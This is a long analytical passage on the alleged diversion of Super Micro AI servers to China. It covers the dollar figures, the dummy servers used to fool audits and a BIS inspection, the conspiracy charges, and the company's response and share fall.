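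The texts fit both accounts, so they are weak evidence that Liaw knew where the servers were going. They are better evidence that he kept close track of the export rules. That matters because prosecutors must prove he acted wilfully, and a man who organised deliveries around a compliance date would have trouble claiming he paid no attention to the rules.

A message from March 2025 is more difficult for the defence. Gerut reports that the same executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to calm him and then kept asking about GPU orders. An innocent customer might worry that the authorities would start to suspect every large buyer in the region, but a senior executive who received such a message from an honest customer would normally ask what he was concerned about or pass it to the compliance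 team. Much depends on what Liaw said to calm him, which could have been that he had nothing to hide or that the authorities wouldn't find out.

### The holds and the weeks before the deadline

Super Micro's compliance staff could still stop deliveries and had placed holds on Company-1, but *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* gives no dates for those holds. Any hold in April 2025 must have been brief or incomplete, because the largest burst of trade in the case began late that month.

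According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme diverted at least $510 million of US-assembled servers to China in roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. That is more than five times what Company-1 spent in the whole quarter to June 2024, and about a fifth of the $2.5 billion it spent over two years. Prosecutors say the scheme grew "more brazen over time", and these weeks are their main example.

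The burst ended at about the time the new rule was due to apply, which fits the messages well. The obvious explanation is a rush to beat the deadline, but supply may also have affected the timing. Nvidia was producing more B200s that spring than it had in the winter, so Super Micro may have delivered then partly because it finally had the chips. Liaw had promised the 512 B200s for February, so they either went out well before the burst or were late. A late delivery would suggest that supply was a constraint.

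The Justice Department's wording leaves some doubt about what happened in those weeks. Its announcement applies the dates to the diversion itself, which would mean that the servers left for China between late April and mid-May. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which cites the indictment, applies them to the sales and puts the diversion later. The second version fits better with the route through Taiwan and Company-1, which involved at least two deliveries and a change of boxes. If the first is correct, many of the servers must have left Super Micro's American factories earlier in the spring.

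### What the two dollar figures measure

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department says that many of these servers were assembled in the United States. It alleges that "massive quantities" of servers reached China but does not give a total. Some of the servers Company-1 bought may never have got there, for instance because they were still in a warehouse when the scheme ended.

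The $510 million is a narrower and firmer allegation. It is a minimum that covers only servers assembled in the United States, in a period of about three weeks, and prosecutors say all of them went to China. The place of assembly matters because one of the charges is conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the United States, which requires the goods to have been in the country first. US controls can still apply to a server built in Taiwan around Nvidia chips, but prosecutors would need a less direct legal argument.

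Press reports often merge the two figures. Reuters described a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of servers in its October 2026 report on Sun's plea, and CRN wrote that the defendants had allegedly shipped that amount. Reuters's description is defensible, because people can conspire to divert more than they deliver, but CRN's goes further than the Justice Department did. The department encouraged the confusion with a headline on its Manhattan office's announcement about "Billions of Dollars' Worth of Servers".

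Both figures also measure sales to Company-1 at Super Micro's prices, not what buyers in China paid. Brokers who took the risk of moving banned goods presumably wanted a markup, so the trade was probably worth more in China than these figures.

### How many chips

The Justice Department gives no count of chips and no price per server, so any estimate has to start from an assumed price. An eight-chip H100 server cost roughly $300,000 in 2024, and one with B200s could cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the $510 million included both B200 and H200 servers, which makes a figure in the middle reasonable. At $400,000 a server:

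$510 million ÷ $400,000 = 1,275 servers, or 10,200 chips

$2.5 billion ÷ $400,000 = 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips

The table shows how far the answer moves with the price.

| Assumed price of an eight-chip server | Servers for $510 million | Chips | Servers for $2.5 billion | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 1,700 | 13,600 | 8,300 | 67,000 |
| $400,000 | 1,275 | 10,200 | 6,250 | 50,000 |
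| $500,000 | 1,020 | 8,200 | 5,000 | 40,000 |

The three weeks in spring would therefore account for roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips, and all of Company-1's purchases for 40,000 to 67,000. Both ranges may be slightly high, because large orders often include network equipment, storage and support contracts as well as servers. A B200 has more than twice the processing performance of an H100, so at the higher prices in the table the same money buys fewer chips but more computing power.

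The number of diverted chips is uncertain less because of the price than because we don't know how much of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China. It could be as low as 8,000 if only the $510 million in servers did, or more than 60,000 if nearly all of them did. For comparison, Elon Musk's Colossus began with about 100,000 H100s. A Chinese developer with 10,000 of these chips in one place could train a serious language model, and one with 50,000 would have been among the better-equipped AI companies in the world in 2025. But the servers probably went to several buyers, since prosecutors refer to customers and destinations in the plural.

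If the estimate is right, it would also have been hard to pretend that Company-1 was using all this equipment. At 10 kilowatts each, 6,250 servers would draw more than 60 megawatts, about twenty times what the purchases of the June 2024 quarter would have needed. A few leases might have explained the earlier orders, but 60 megawatts is enough for a very large data centre or several ordinary ones, and local power companies usually know about such facilities.

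Another American prosecution gives a sense of the size of a large smuggling order at the time. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a defendant named English ordered servers in October 2023, 600 of which were to contain chips from a Californian manufacturer, and tried to buy another 500 in April 2024, each time with a Thai company as the supposed customer. Neither sale went through, and in the first case the chip manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. Together, these 1,100 servers are slightly fewer than the middle estimate of how many Company-1 allegedly sent on to China in three weeks.

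### "Hundreds of servers"

One official statement seems to contradict these numbers. In the national version of the Justice Department's announcement, James Barnacle, who heads the FBI's New York office, accuses the defendants of "diverting hundreds of servers" to Chinese customers. In the version from the department's Manhattan office, he accuses them of "conspiring to divert significant quantities of servers". The department did not explain the difference in either version.

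If Barnacle meant the whole $2.5 billion, "hundreds" cannot be right for eight-chip servers, because even 999 of them would have had to cost about $2.5 million each. "Hundreds" is more plausible for the $510 million. That sum would buy fewer than 1,000 servers at slightly over $510,000 each, and an expensive B200 model could have cost that much. Barnacle may have meant the spring shipments, or a smaller set of servers that investigators had traced one by one, or he may have been speaking loosely.

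The Manhattan wording is safer because it omits the number and alleges a conspiracy, which is what the indictment charges, instead of stating that the men completed the diversion. Both versions allege that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas meant to stand in for the missing machines. Hiding the absence of a few hundred servers would not take thousands of replicas, so the department's account of the concealment supports an estimate in the thousands.

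### Company-1's share of Super Micro's sales

The Wire China calculates that Company-1 provided 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, which implies total revenue of about $50 billion for the two years. That share is well above the 1.9% that Company-1 contributed in the quarter to June 2024.

The average probably understates how much Company-1 mattered to Super Micro while it was buying. Super Micro's sales rose sharply at the end of the period, reaching $12.68 billion in the final three months of 2025, according to The Stack. If Company-1 bought little in that quarter, it accounted for nearly 7% of Super Micro's sales over the preceding 21 months.

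The size of these sales strengthens the alleged financial motive. At Super Micro's mid-2024 margin, $2.5 billion in sales would produce about $280 million in gross profit, and Liaw's 2.6% share of that would be around $7 million. An extra $510 million in one quarter could also determine whether the company met its sales forecasts, and so move the share price. The size of the sales is also a problem for Super Micro, because its most senior managers, including those nobody has accused, should have been familiar with such a large customer.

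## Fake servers, inspections and discovery, August to December 2025

Super Micro's compliance team paused shipments to Company-1 in April 2025 but quickly lifted the pause, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*. The article cites the indictment for the pause and unnamed sources for the claims in its headline. The three weeks in which $510 million of servers allegedly went to China began late that month. A few months later, the team ordered a second audit of Company-1, and this time the auditors expected to see the servers.

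### The audit of August 2025

Such an audit checks whether the customer still has the servers in its Southeast Asian warehouses or has sent them to China. The October 2024 audit had not established this, because Chang allegedly interfered with it. Gerut describes the August audit as more rigorous, and prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China by then.

The defendants allegedly put thousands of dummy servers in place of the real ones. Gerut, drawing on the indictment, attributes the August staging to Sun and Chang. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus to take workers between their hotel and the warehouse. The replicas were in Super Micro boxes. Prosecutors haven't explained where those boxes came from, but moving the real servers into unmarked boxes would have left plenty of branded ones behind.

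Afterwards Sun texted Liaw that the audit had run smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. "That's spectacular!" Liaw allegedly replied, and within days he was placing new orders. His delight could be innocent, since an executive might be just as pleased that an honest customer had passed an audit. It is harder to explain why he heard the news from Sun, an outside contractor who brokered orders, because a director would normally hear the result of a compliance audit from the compliance team.

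The sources disagree on the number of dummy servers. Gerut writes of "hundreds" and the Justice Department of "thousands". If most of the 2,107 units in the three warehouses were fake, "thousands" is more accurate. At $400,000 each, 2,107 real servers would have cost about $843 million, roughly a third of what Company-1 spent over the two years. So even if every unit had passed inspection, most of the purchases would have been unaccounted for, unless the auditors checked the rest elsewhere.

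It is unclear who counted the servers. According to Gerut, Super Micro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Bloomberg refers to "one of" the auditors, so a colleague may have stayed behind to count. If nobody did, the number 2,107 may have come from the people who set out the boxes. The Justice Department published photographs of some of the dummy servers in one of the warehouses, but did not say who took them or whether anyone sent them to Super Micro as proof. An absent auditor would have needed similar evidence to write a report. Prosecutors have not charged the auditor. Accepting hospitality from a company one is auditing is poor practice, but it is far from joining a conspiracy.

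### Why the count could be fooled

The manufacturer gives each server a serial number, records it when the server ships, and prints it on labels for the machine and its box. An auditor counting servers in a warehouse compares a list of these numbers with the labels, and the customer passes if every number on the list appears on a label. This works well against theft and bad record-keeping, since a thief rarely replaces a stolen server with a labelled replica. But it assumes that labels stay on the machines they came with. If someone moves or copies them, the auditor can confirm only that the customer has the right labels.

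Help from inside the seller makes such a deception much easier. An auditor can normally compare two independent sets of records, the seller's and the buyer's, but Chang worked for the seller while allegedly arranging the deception with the buyer. A manager in his position could learn which serial numbers the auditors would look for, which warehouses they would visit, how closely they were likely to look and when they would come. The date matters because assembling 100 people and a fleet of forklifts takes time. An unannounced visit would have been much harder to prepare for, provided that the sales staff didn't know about it either.

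The auditors might also have asked why the servers were still in boxes. A cloud company earns nothing from a server it has not switched on, and AI chips lose value quickly as Nvidia releases faster ones. Company-1's false leases showed ample data-centre space, yet by August 2025 it was supposedly keeping at least 2,107 machines in storage. A late building or a delayed connection to the power grid could have been an honest reason for this, so the boxes alone would not have proved anything. But an auditor who had the leases and knew about the boxes could have asked to see the empty data-centre space.

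The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* treats the episode as a failure of the whole system, arguing that export controls depend almost entirely on what buyers declare and on the honesty of each company in the chain. That fairly describes how Company-1 got its servers before August 2025, while most of the people checking worked for the seller. It fits the following months less well, because BIS then stepped in, although most of the servers had probably gone by then.

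### Sobbing emojis and the BIS hold

Also in August, one of the brokers sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department press release about more arrests for smuggling AI chips. Liaw allegedly replied with a string of sobbing-face emojis and kept working with Chang and Sun. Gerut does not identify the people arrested. They may have been Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals whom the US authorities had just accused of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, partly through Malaysia and Singapore. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reported that case in the first week of August, but only the timing connects it to the message.

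The emojis are poor evidence of what Liaw knew. A jury could read them as fear, a joke, or dismay that his whole market was getting a bad name. The sender matters more than the reply, because a broker who allegedly had customers in China thought Liaw would want to hear about the arrests. Five months earlier, an executive at Company-1 had sent Liaw similar news and said he was worried.

Several days after the audit, BIS requested a hold on all shipments to Company-1. Super Micro's own staff had placed the earlier holds, in October 2024 and April 2025, and a co-founder could press them to release the servers, but he had no such influence over BIS. The request was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026, according to Bloomberg.

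If Super Micro complied, Company-1 received nothing more after August 2025, and the orders Liaw placed after the audit were never filled. Nearly all of the $2.5 billion in servers must then have shipped in about 20 months. The hold also makes it likely that Company-1 contributed little or nothing to Super Micro's record sales in the last quarter of the year. The company could evidently grow without this customer. That weakens the argument that it needed the Chinese trade, though it is weaker evidence of how things looked to Liaw in the spring.

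### The inspection of December 2025

In December a BIS officer came to see the servers. This was a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. It has much the same purpose as Super Micro's audit, but the inspector works for the government and has no stake in the sale. BIS has few officers abroad, and they have no police powers there. They rely on the cooperation of the buyer and usually the local government, so the buyer tends to know they are coming.

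Sun and Broker-1, an uncharged middleman who allegedly helped send servers to China, appear to have known. Before the visit, prosecutors say, they went to a warehouse rented by Company-1 and unpacked dummy servers, some of them left over from August. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, put them on the replicas and the boxes, then repacked everything. Warm air softens the glue, so stickers can be removed intact and reused. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the Justice Department published two stills with the men circled.

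The origin of the stickers is uncertain. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the labels came off the real machines. The Justice Department mentions only the boxes and the dummy servers, and by December the real machines had allegedly been gone for months. The men could have peeled the labels off before the servers left and kept them. Or they could have been moving labels between dummy servers, because BIS wanted to see different serial numbers from those the auditors had checked. That would explain why dummy servers that had already passed one inspection needed new labels for the next.

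When the officer arrived, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm, and answered questions. The indictment accuses him of making false statements to the officer about servers that were already in China, according to AsiaOne. Unlike the lies to the auditors, which deceived a private company, lying to a federal officer during an inspection interferes directly with the government's work, which is the focus of the charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Sun has since pleaded guilty to that charge and to conspiring to obstruct justice, but AsiaOne's account of the inspection comes from the indictment, not from anything he said in court.

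It is also unclear whether the staging fooled the officer. The Justice Department calls it "an attempt to pass" the inspection and does not say whether it worked. In a letter published by Supermicro (2026), Charles Liang maintained that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since its auditors look less careless if the same boxes fooled BIS. But BIS did not lift its hold, and the indictment followed about three months later, so any deception of the government did not last long. The officer may well have gone there expecting to find fakes.

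### What a test of working servers would have shown

As far as published accounts show, neither inspection involved switching on a server. The Next Web describes the replicas as never booted. The inspectors could probably have exposed the deception within minutes by asking to start one.

On a real AI server, Nvidia's standard management software lists each chip's model, memory, temperature and power use. It also lists the serial number stored in the chip's electronics, which, unlike a printed label, can't be removed with a hair dryer. An inspector could compare these serial numbers with the records that Nvidia and Super Micro made when they built the machine.

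The inspector could then give the chips some work to do. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with 16,384 rows and columns, takes about 8.8 trillion operations:

2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 trillion

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each multiplication takes at least 0.009 seconds, and a thousand would take around 10 to 15 seconds in practice. The previous model, the A100, would need at least 28 seconds for the same thousand. The test would therefore also catch someone who had put older, cheaper chips in a real case.

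A determined forger might hide a small computer in the replica and program it to display the expected answers. An inspector could detect this by making up a random number on the spot and having the chip sign it with the secret digital key that Nvidia builds into each H100, H200 and B200. Only the real chip can produce the signature, and Nvidia can confirm which chip it was. The inspector would have to unplug the server from the internet first, because otherwise the replica could send the number to a real server in China and return its signature.

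Nobody would need to test all 2,107 machines. If a share *f* of them are fake and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of missing the fraud is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If half the servers are fake, five tests miss the fraud about 3% of the time. If only a tenth are fake, 30 tests miss it about 4% of the time. If they are all fake, one test is enough. A warehouse can't power thousands of AI servers at once, but it can usually supply the roughly 10 kilowatts that one needs. The inspector needs to choose which machines to test, because a host could keep a few real servers near the door and offer those.

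Such a test could have shown whether the servers were there that day, but not whether missing servers were in China or whether the others would stay. The Next Web cites reporting by Tom's Hardware, a technology site, that accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of setting up data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then sending the chips on. Working servers in a real building would have passed every test described here. Catching that kind of fraud takes repeated visits, or chips that report their own location, as some members of Congress want.

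### How the scheme came to light

The Justice Department has not said what first alerted investigators. The press accounts of the indictment also give no reason for the BIS hold of August 2025, the earliest known sign that the government suspected Company-1.

BIS made its request only days after Super Micro's auditors had been to the warehouses, which suggests a link to the audit. One of the auditors may have reported doubts, or the compliance team may have told BIS about the audit in advance. The other evidence goes against this. Sun thought the audit had gone well, and Liang's letter presents the compliance team as a victim of the deception without mentioning any warning from it. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer with no role in the case, told Gerut that the compliance function had "apparently" not detected the scheme, though he was relying on the allegations in the indictment, as most outsiders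 have to. If Super Micro's own staff had raised the alarm, the company would have had every reason to mention it.

BIS could also have noticed the volume of trade. Bloomberg obtained commercial import records for the firm that its sources identify as Company-1, and found that its imports of AI servers fell after the October 2024 audit and climbed steeply in April and May 2025. BIS could have seen the same pattern in the declarations that American exporters file, which it can access. Half a billion dollars of servers in three weeks ought to stand out for a little-known company. The spot checks that Nvidia requested in late 2024 are another possible source of information.

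A tip from another case is just as plausible. The US government brought five chip diversion cases between August 2025 and March 2026, and smugglers may share brokers, shipping firms and customers. The tip could also have come from one of the 100 or so people Sun wanted for the August staging. Most of them probably thought they were moving boxes, but any one of them could have wondered why the servers were so light, or why there were so many in a rented warehouse. There is no evidence that any of them talked to the authorities.

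Bloomberg writes that BIS played a central role in the investigation. BIS stopped the shipments, and its December visit led Sun and Broker-1 to handle the dummy servers again, this time on camera. The footage dates from months after the hold, so it cannot have prompted BIS to stop the shipments. It is probably the most vivid evidence in the case, but it shows two men preparing for an inspection, and neither is Liaw. The Justice Department has not said who owned the cameras or when investigators got the recordings. The footage could have come from the warehouse's ordinary security system, or investigators could have arranged the filming because they already expected the men to stage the servers.

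The FBI investigated alongside BIS and the export control section of the Justice Department's National Security Division. In the Justice Department's announcement, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, credited the FBI with uncovering the alleged conspiracy to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. The announcement does not otherwise describe how the agencies divided the work. The FBI's main contribution may well have been the private messages, because they tie Liaw to the warehouses and investigators get such messages through search warrants or a cooperating witness more often than through an export inspection.

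*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* records that prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, two days before the arrests. The indictment quoted Liaw's texts, so investigators must have had them before they could take his phone when they arrested him. Encryption protects messages in transit, but anyone who can open either phone, or an unprotected backup of it, can read them. Investigators may have searched a device at the border, obtained a backup with a warrant, or persuaded someone else in the conversations to hand over a copy. The last possibility would be the most serious for Liaw, because that person could also explain to a jury what the messages meant.

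Super Micro's compliance staff contributed to the discovery less directly. They did not stop the diversion, and at least one of them was allegedly out enjoying himself while it was being covered up. But their holds and audits forced the people behind the scheme to keep producing new deceptions, each of which left evidence. The first audit led to the false leases, and the second led to the dummy servers and the text about 2,107 units.

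Other employees may have made the audits easier to defeat. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that after an inquiry by its board, the company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. It did not say what they had done or whether any had been involved in the inspections.

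## The arrests and the charges, March 2026

Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on Tuesday, March 17, 2026, which kept it secret until agents could act on it. On Thursday, March 19, federal agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, and both men appeared in federal court in San Jose the same day, according to eWeek. Liaw probably had little warning. On Monday, March 16, he was at Nvidia's developer conference. Singh and colleagues describe a photograph posted online by Super Micro that shows Liaw standing near Charles Liang as Liang greeted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

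Scannell reported in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that Liaw obtained bail while Sun stayed in custody to await a detention hearing. Only Chang, whom the U.S. Department of Justice called a fugitive, was at large. One line of Gerut's article that evening mistakenly described Sun as at large.

Chang had not appeared in court when Sun changed his plea in October, and AsiaOne's report of that plea mentions a lawyer for Chang but no arrest. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so Chang may be safe from extradition if he is in Taiwan and avoids travelling to a country that has one. The Manhattan court cannot begin Chang's trial without him, because the Supreme Court held in Crosby v. United States (1993) that a defendant must be present when his trial starts. Meanwhile, the charges against him remain pending. His absence could help Liaw, whose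 lawyers can blame Chang without him there to respond.

### The three charges

Prosecutors charged each man with the same three conspiracies.

| Conspiracy to | Statute | Maximum prison term | What the men must have agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate export controls | Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4819) | 20 years | Send controlled servers to China without a licence, knowing that this was unlawful |
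| Smuggle goods from the United States | General conspiracy statute (18 U.S.C. 371) | 5 years | Send servers out of the United States contrary to law |
| Defraud the United States | General conspiracy statute (18 U.S.C. 371) | 5 years | Obstruct the government's export controls by deceit |

The maximum sentences add up to 30 years, but judges rarely impose that much. They start from federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend roughly five to six and a half years for a first offender who evaded national security controls. A leading role or an abuse of trust can increase that. BIS lists these chips under controls for "regional stability", so the defence might argue for the guidelines' lower starting point of about a year and a half.

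A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and prosecutors can prove one without showing that any particular server reached China. The general conspiracy statute also requires at least one conspirator to "do any act to effect the object of the conspiracy" (quoted in Federal Bar Association, 2019), and a single purchase order would be enough.

Prosecutors in Florida took a different approach in another case about Nvidia chips, charging one defendant, Hon Ning Ho, with four export violations and three counts of smuggling as well as conspiracy. Each smuggling count carries up to 10 years in prison, twice the maximum for conspiring to smuggle. The Manhattan prosecutors may have preferred conspiracy charges to avoid having to trace individual shipments into China.

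### What prosecutors must prove

The export charge is the most serious and has the most demanding test of a defendant's state of mind. The Export Control Reform Act makes it unlawful to "violate, attempt to violate, conspire to violate, or cause a violation" of the export rules, but its criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully. In Bryan v. United States (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court held that a person acts wilfully if he knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which law he is breaking.

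Prosecutors must therefore show that Liaw knew the servers were going to China and knew that sending them there was illegal. They don't have to show that he knew the performance threshold for an AI chip. His knowledge of the law looks fairly easy to prove, given his experience in international sales and his messages about May 13. Proving that he knew the destination depends mainly on whether prosecutors can tie him personally to the encrypted messages about delivery addresses in China.

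Two legal rules could help prosecutors make their case against Liaw. Under the federal rules of evidence, a jury may consider one conspirator's messages against another if the judge finds it more likely than not that both belonged to the conspiracy and that the writer was trying to advance it. Chang's messages could therefore count against Liaw even if Chang never comes to court. A jury may also infer that a defendant knew the truth if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. In United States v. Svoboda (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Manhattan allowed this inference about a conspiracy's unlawful aims. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to take part. The inference would matter if Liaw claimed that he never asked Company-1 where its servers went.

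The Justice Department's announcements describe sales in 2024 and 2025, but AsiaOne, citing the indictment, dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023. Both can be right, since people normally agree on a plan before placing orders. The earlier date may matter because it falls in the month when BIS tightened its chip rules, about two months before Liaw rejoined the board.

To prove the smuggling charge, prosecutors must show that the men agreed to send goods out of the United States knowing the export was illegal. The most relevant allegation is that $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China in the spring of 2025. The unmarked boxes are weaker evidence than they look, because the servers were repackaged in Asia, after the export. The boxes do suggest that the people who ordered the repackaging knew the final shipment to China was illegal.

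In Hammerschmidt v. United States (1924), the Supreme Court held that the charge of defrauding the United States covers agreements to obstruct a lawful government function by dishonest means, even if the government loses no money. The alleged deception of the BIS officer in December 2025 closely fits that description, but it concerns Sun and Broker-1, while Liaw's reported messages about an inspection concern Super Micro's own audit in August.

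To close that gap, prosecutors can cite encrypted messages in which, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants and others discussed hiding the scheme from the compliance team and from "U.S. authorities". They can also argue that export controls depend on exporters to check their customers and report truthfully to the government, so anyone who gives an exporter false records also deceives BIS. That argument would cover the false leases and end-user records of 2024, which long predate any federal officer's visit to a warehouse.

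The smuggling and fraud charges overlap, which gives the defence a technical objection. Prosecutors brought both under the general conspiracy statute, but the Supreme Court held in Braverman v. United States (1942) that a single agreement to break several laws is one conspiracy under that statute. In an older arms-export case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the *Indictment* of Philip Chaohui He combined illegal exports and smuggling in one conspiracy count. Even if the objection succeeded, it would probably remove only one of the five-year counts and leave the export charge in place.

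### Why Super Micro is not a defendant

Prosecutors refer to Super Micro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer" and describe it as a target of the deception. Fortune (2026) noted that prosecutors had not accused Charles Liang or Sara Liu of wrongdoing either.

American law would have allowed prosecutors to charge Super Micro itself. Since New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909), a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Liaw's job was to develop business, and the Justice Department says the motive was to increase sales. Most of the profit from those sales would have gone to Super Micro. A company also has no complete defence in showing that the employee broke its policy. In United States v. Ionia Management (2009), the appeals court that covers Manhattan refused to make prosecutors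 prove that a company lacked an effective compliance programme.

Companies do face such charges. In 2020 a federal grand jury indicted a Californian electronics distributor, its president and an employee over exports to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *California-Based Company, Company President and Employee Indicted in Alleged Scheme*, 2020). But that distributor was the president's own company, so his intentions and the firm's were probably much the same. Super Micro is a large public company with compliance staff who tried, at least at times, to stop the shipments.

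The decision not to charge the company was therefore probably more a matter of judgement than law. In such decisions, federal prosecutors weigh how widespread the misconduct was, how good the company's compliance programme is, whether it cooperated and how much a prosecution would hurt innocent employees and shareholders. Tactics may also have mattered, because the compliance staff are likely to be important witnesses to the false records and will be more convincing as people whom Liaw deceived than as employees of a co-defendant. Liaw's lawyers may respond that the company knew what he knew and is now blaming him.

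Scannell reports, from the indictment, that Sun supplied photographs and videos of the dummy servers to the auditor, who was off site being entertained by Company-1. Even if the auditor's employer was deceived, this detail is unflattering to it, because an employee who accepts a supplier's or customer's pictures in place of an inspection makes himself easy to defraud.

Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they could still add the company as a defendant. BIS could also impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone at Super Micro acted wilfully. The maximum is generally twice the value of the transactions, or just over $1 billion for the $510 million of servers alone.

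### Super Micro's first response

In a statement on the day of the arrests, Supermicro said it had placed Liaw and Chang on administrative leave and ended its relationship with Sun. It called the alleged conduct "a contravention of the Company's policies and compliance controls" and said twice that it was not a defendant.

The company also wrote that prosecutors had told it about the indictment that day, but that it "has been cooperating fully" with the investigation. It must therefore have known of an investigation before March 19. If it received the BIS request of August 2025 to stop shipments to Company-1, it had known for seven months that the government was worried about this customer. Liaw remained a director and senior vice president throughout. Keeping him in those posts would be hard to defend if the company knew he was a suspect, but investigators often ask for documents without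 revealing whom they suspect, and they had good reason not to alert him.

Liaw resigned from the board on March 20, leaving eight directors. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Announces Resignation of Board Member Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw* (2026) gave no reason. The company's SEC filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, says only that he did not resign over a disagreement with the company.

On the same day, the company made DeAnna Luna its acting chief compliance officer. The chief financial officer had held that post for at least part of 2024, but Luna was a specialist who had managed export licensing at Intel. She had been Super Micro's vice president for trade and sanctions compliance since joining in 2024, so she presumably already had some responsibility for the checks that the defendants allegedly defeated. Prosecutors have not accused her of anything.

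By March 24, Super Micro had cut its remaining ties with Liaw and Chang. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) told customers and investors that the company appeared to be the victim of "elaborate schemes orchestrated by these individuals" and that the affair had "no impact on our business operations". Liaw, who had co-founded the company with Liang more than thirty years earlier, entered a plea a week after the letter.

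### The fall in the shares

Press reports give the fall in Super Micro's shares as 8%, 12% or 33%, and each figure is correct for a different time. Singh and colleagues reported a drop of 8% in after-hours trading on March 19. Gerut put it at roughly 12% later that evening, and DIGITIMES wrote that the shares fell "as much as 12%", so 12% was probably the session's low. On Friday, March 20, the first full day of trading after the news, the shares closed down more than 33%, according to Babu (2026), in *Super Micro’s Liaw exits board following AI chip smuggling charges*. That figure includes the previous night's losses. The shares then recovered 2% after the close.

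Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that the fall wiped out more than $6 billion of the company's market value. That implies Super Micro had been worth about $18 billion. Liaw's holding of $464 million would have lost around $150 million in a day. Investors who had bet against the company made $860 million on the Friday, according to an estimate by the data firm S3 Partners cited in Fortune.

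Sales to Company-1 had probably ended months earlier, so their loss cannot explain much of this. Investors were more likely worried about fines, Nvidia and other customers. Babu quotes analysts at Melius Research who saw an "enormous" risk to revenue as customers reconsidered their suppliers, and who expected Dell to gain most because of its size and closer ties to Nvidia. That fear was reasonable, since Super Micro had thin margins and depended on Nvidia's chips.

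### Nvidia's response

Nvidia announced no change in its dealings with Super Micro. It told reporters that "strict compliance" with export law was a priority, and that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. Singh and colleagues asked whether Nvidia had known of the alleged smuggling and received no immediate answer.

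Withholding support does hurt buyers in China, who cannot easily get a broken eight-chip server repaired or replaced under warranty. If the indictment is accurate, though, customers accepted that risk on half a billion dollars of servers in three weeks. Nvidia also called the enforcement of the rules "rigorous and effective", a claim that the arrests support better than the events of the previous two years do.

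### The pleas of April 1

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan on April 1. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* reported that Liaw was free on a $5 million bond, while Sun's lawyer was still negotiating bail with prosecutors. The bond, which Liaw would owe if he failed to appear in court, was less than 2% of the value of his shares, even after their price fell. Sun, a foreign citizen with a home in Taiwan, was a more obvious flight risk.

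A not guilty plea at this stage requires prosecutors to prove their case and gives the defendant's lawyers time to examine the evidence. The defendant can change the plea later, as Sun did. Judge Ramos set the trial for November 2, 2026, but has since moved it to March 2027.

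## The April 2026 hearing and the claim of a record violation

Two weeks after Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty, members of Congress were citing their case to argue for new laws. On April 16, 2026, the House committee on China held a hearing about how Chinese companies obtain American AI technology. In his prepared opening statement, the committee's chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, ranked the Super Micro case above every other export control violation in US history.

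*China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists three witnesses: Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator; Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute; and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. None of them works for the agencies that investigated the case, so the hearing was mainly a debate about policy.

*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) called the prosecution the "highest-profile case to date" and cited it as proof that China will do whatever it takes to get computing power. Alperovitch noted that many recent smuggling cases ran through middlemen in Southeast Asia. Analysts and the Commerce Department already knew about this route, and he blamed poor enforcement for its staying open. Chan was more reserved about export controls, saying they were "not a panacea" but had bought the United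 States some time, according to Lokmat Times' *China chip smuggling threat alarms US panel* (2026).

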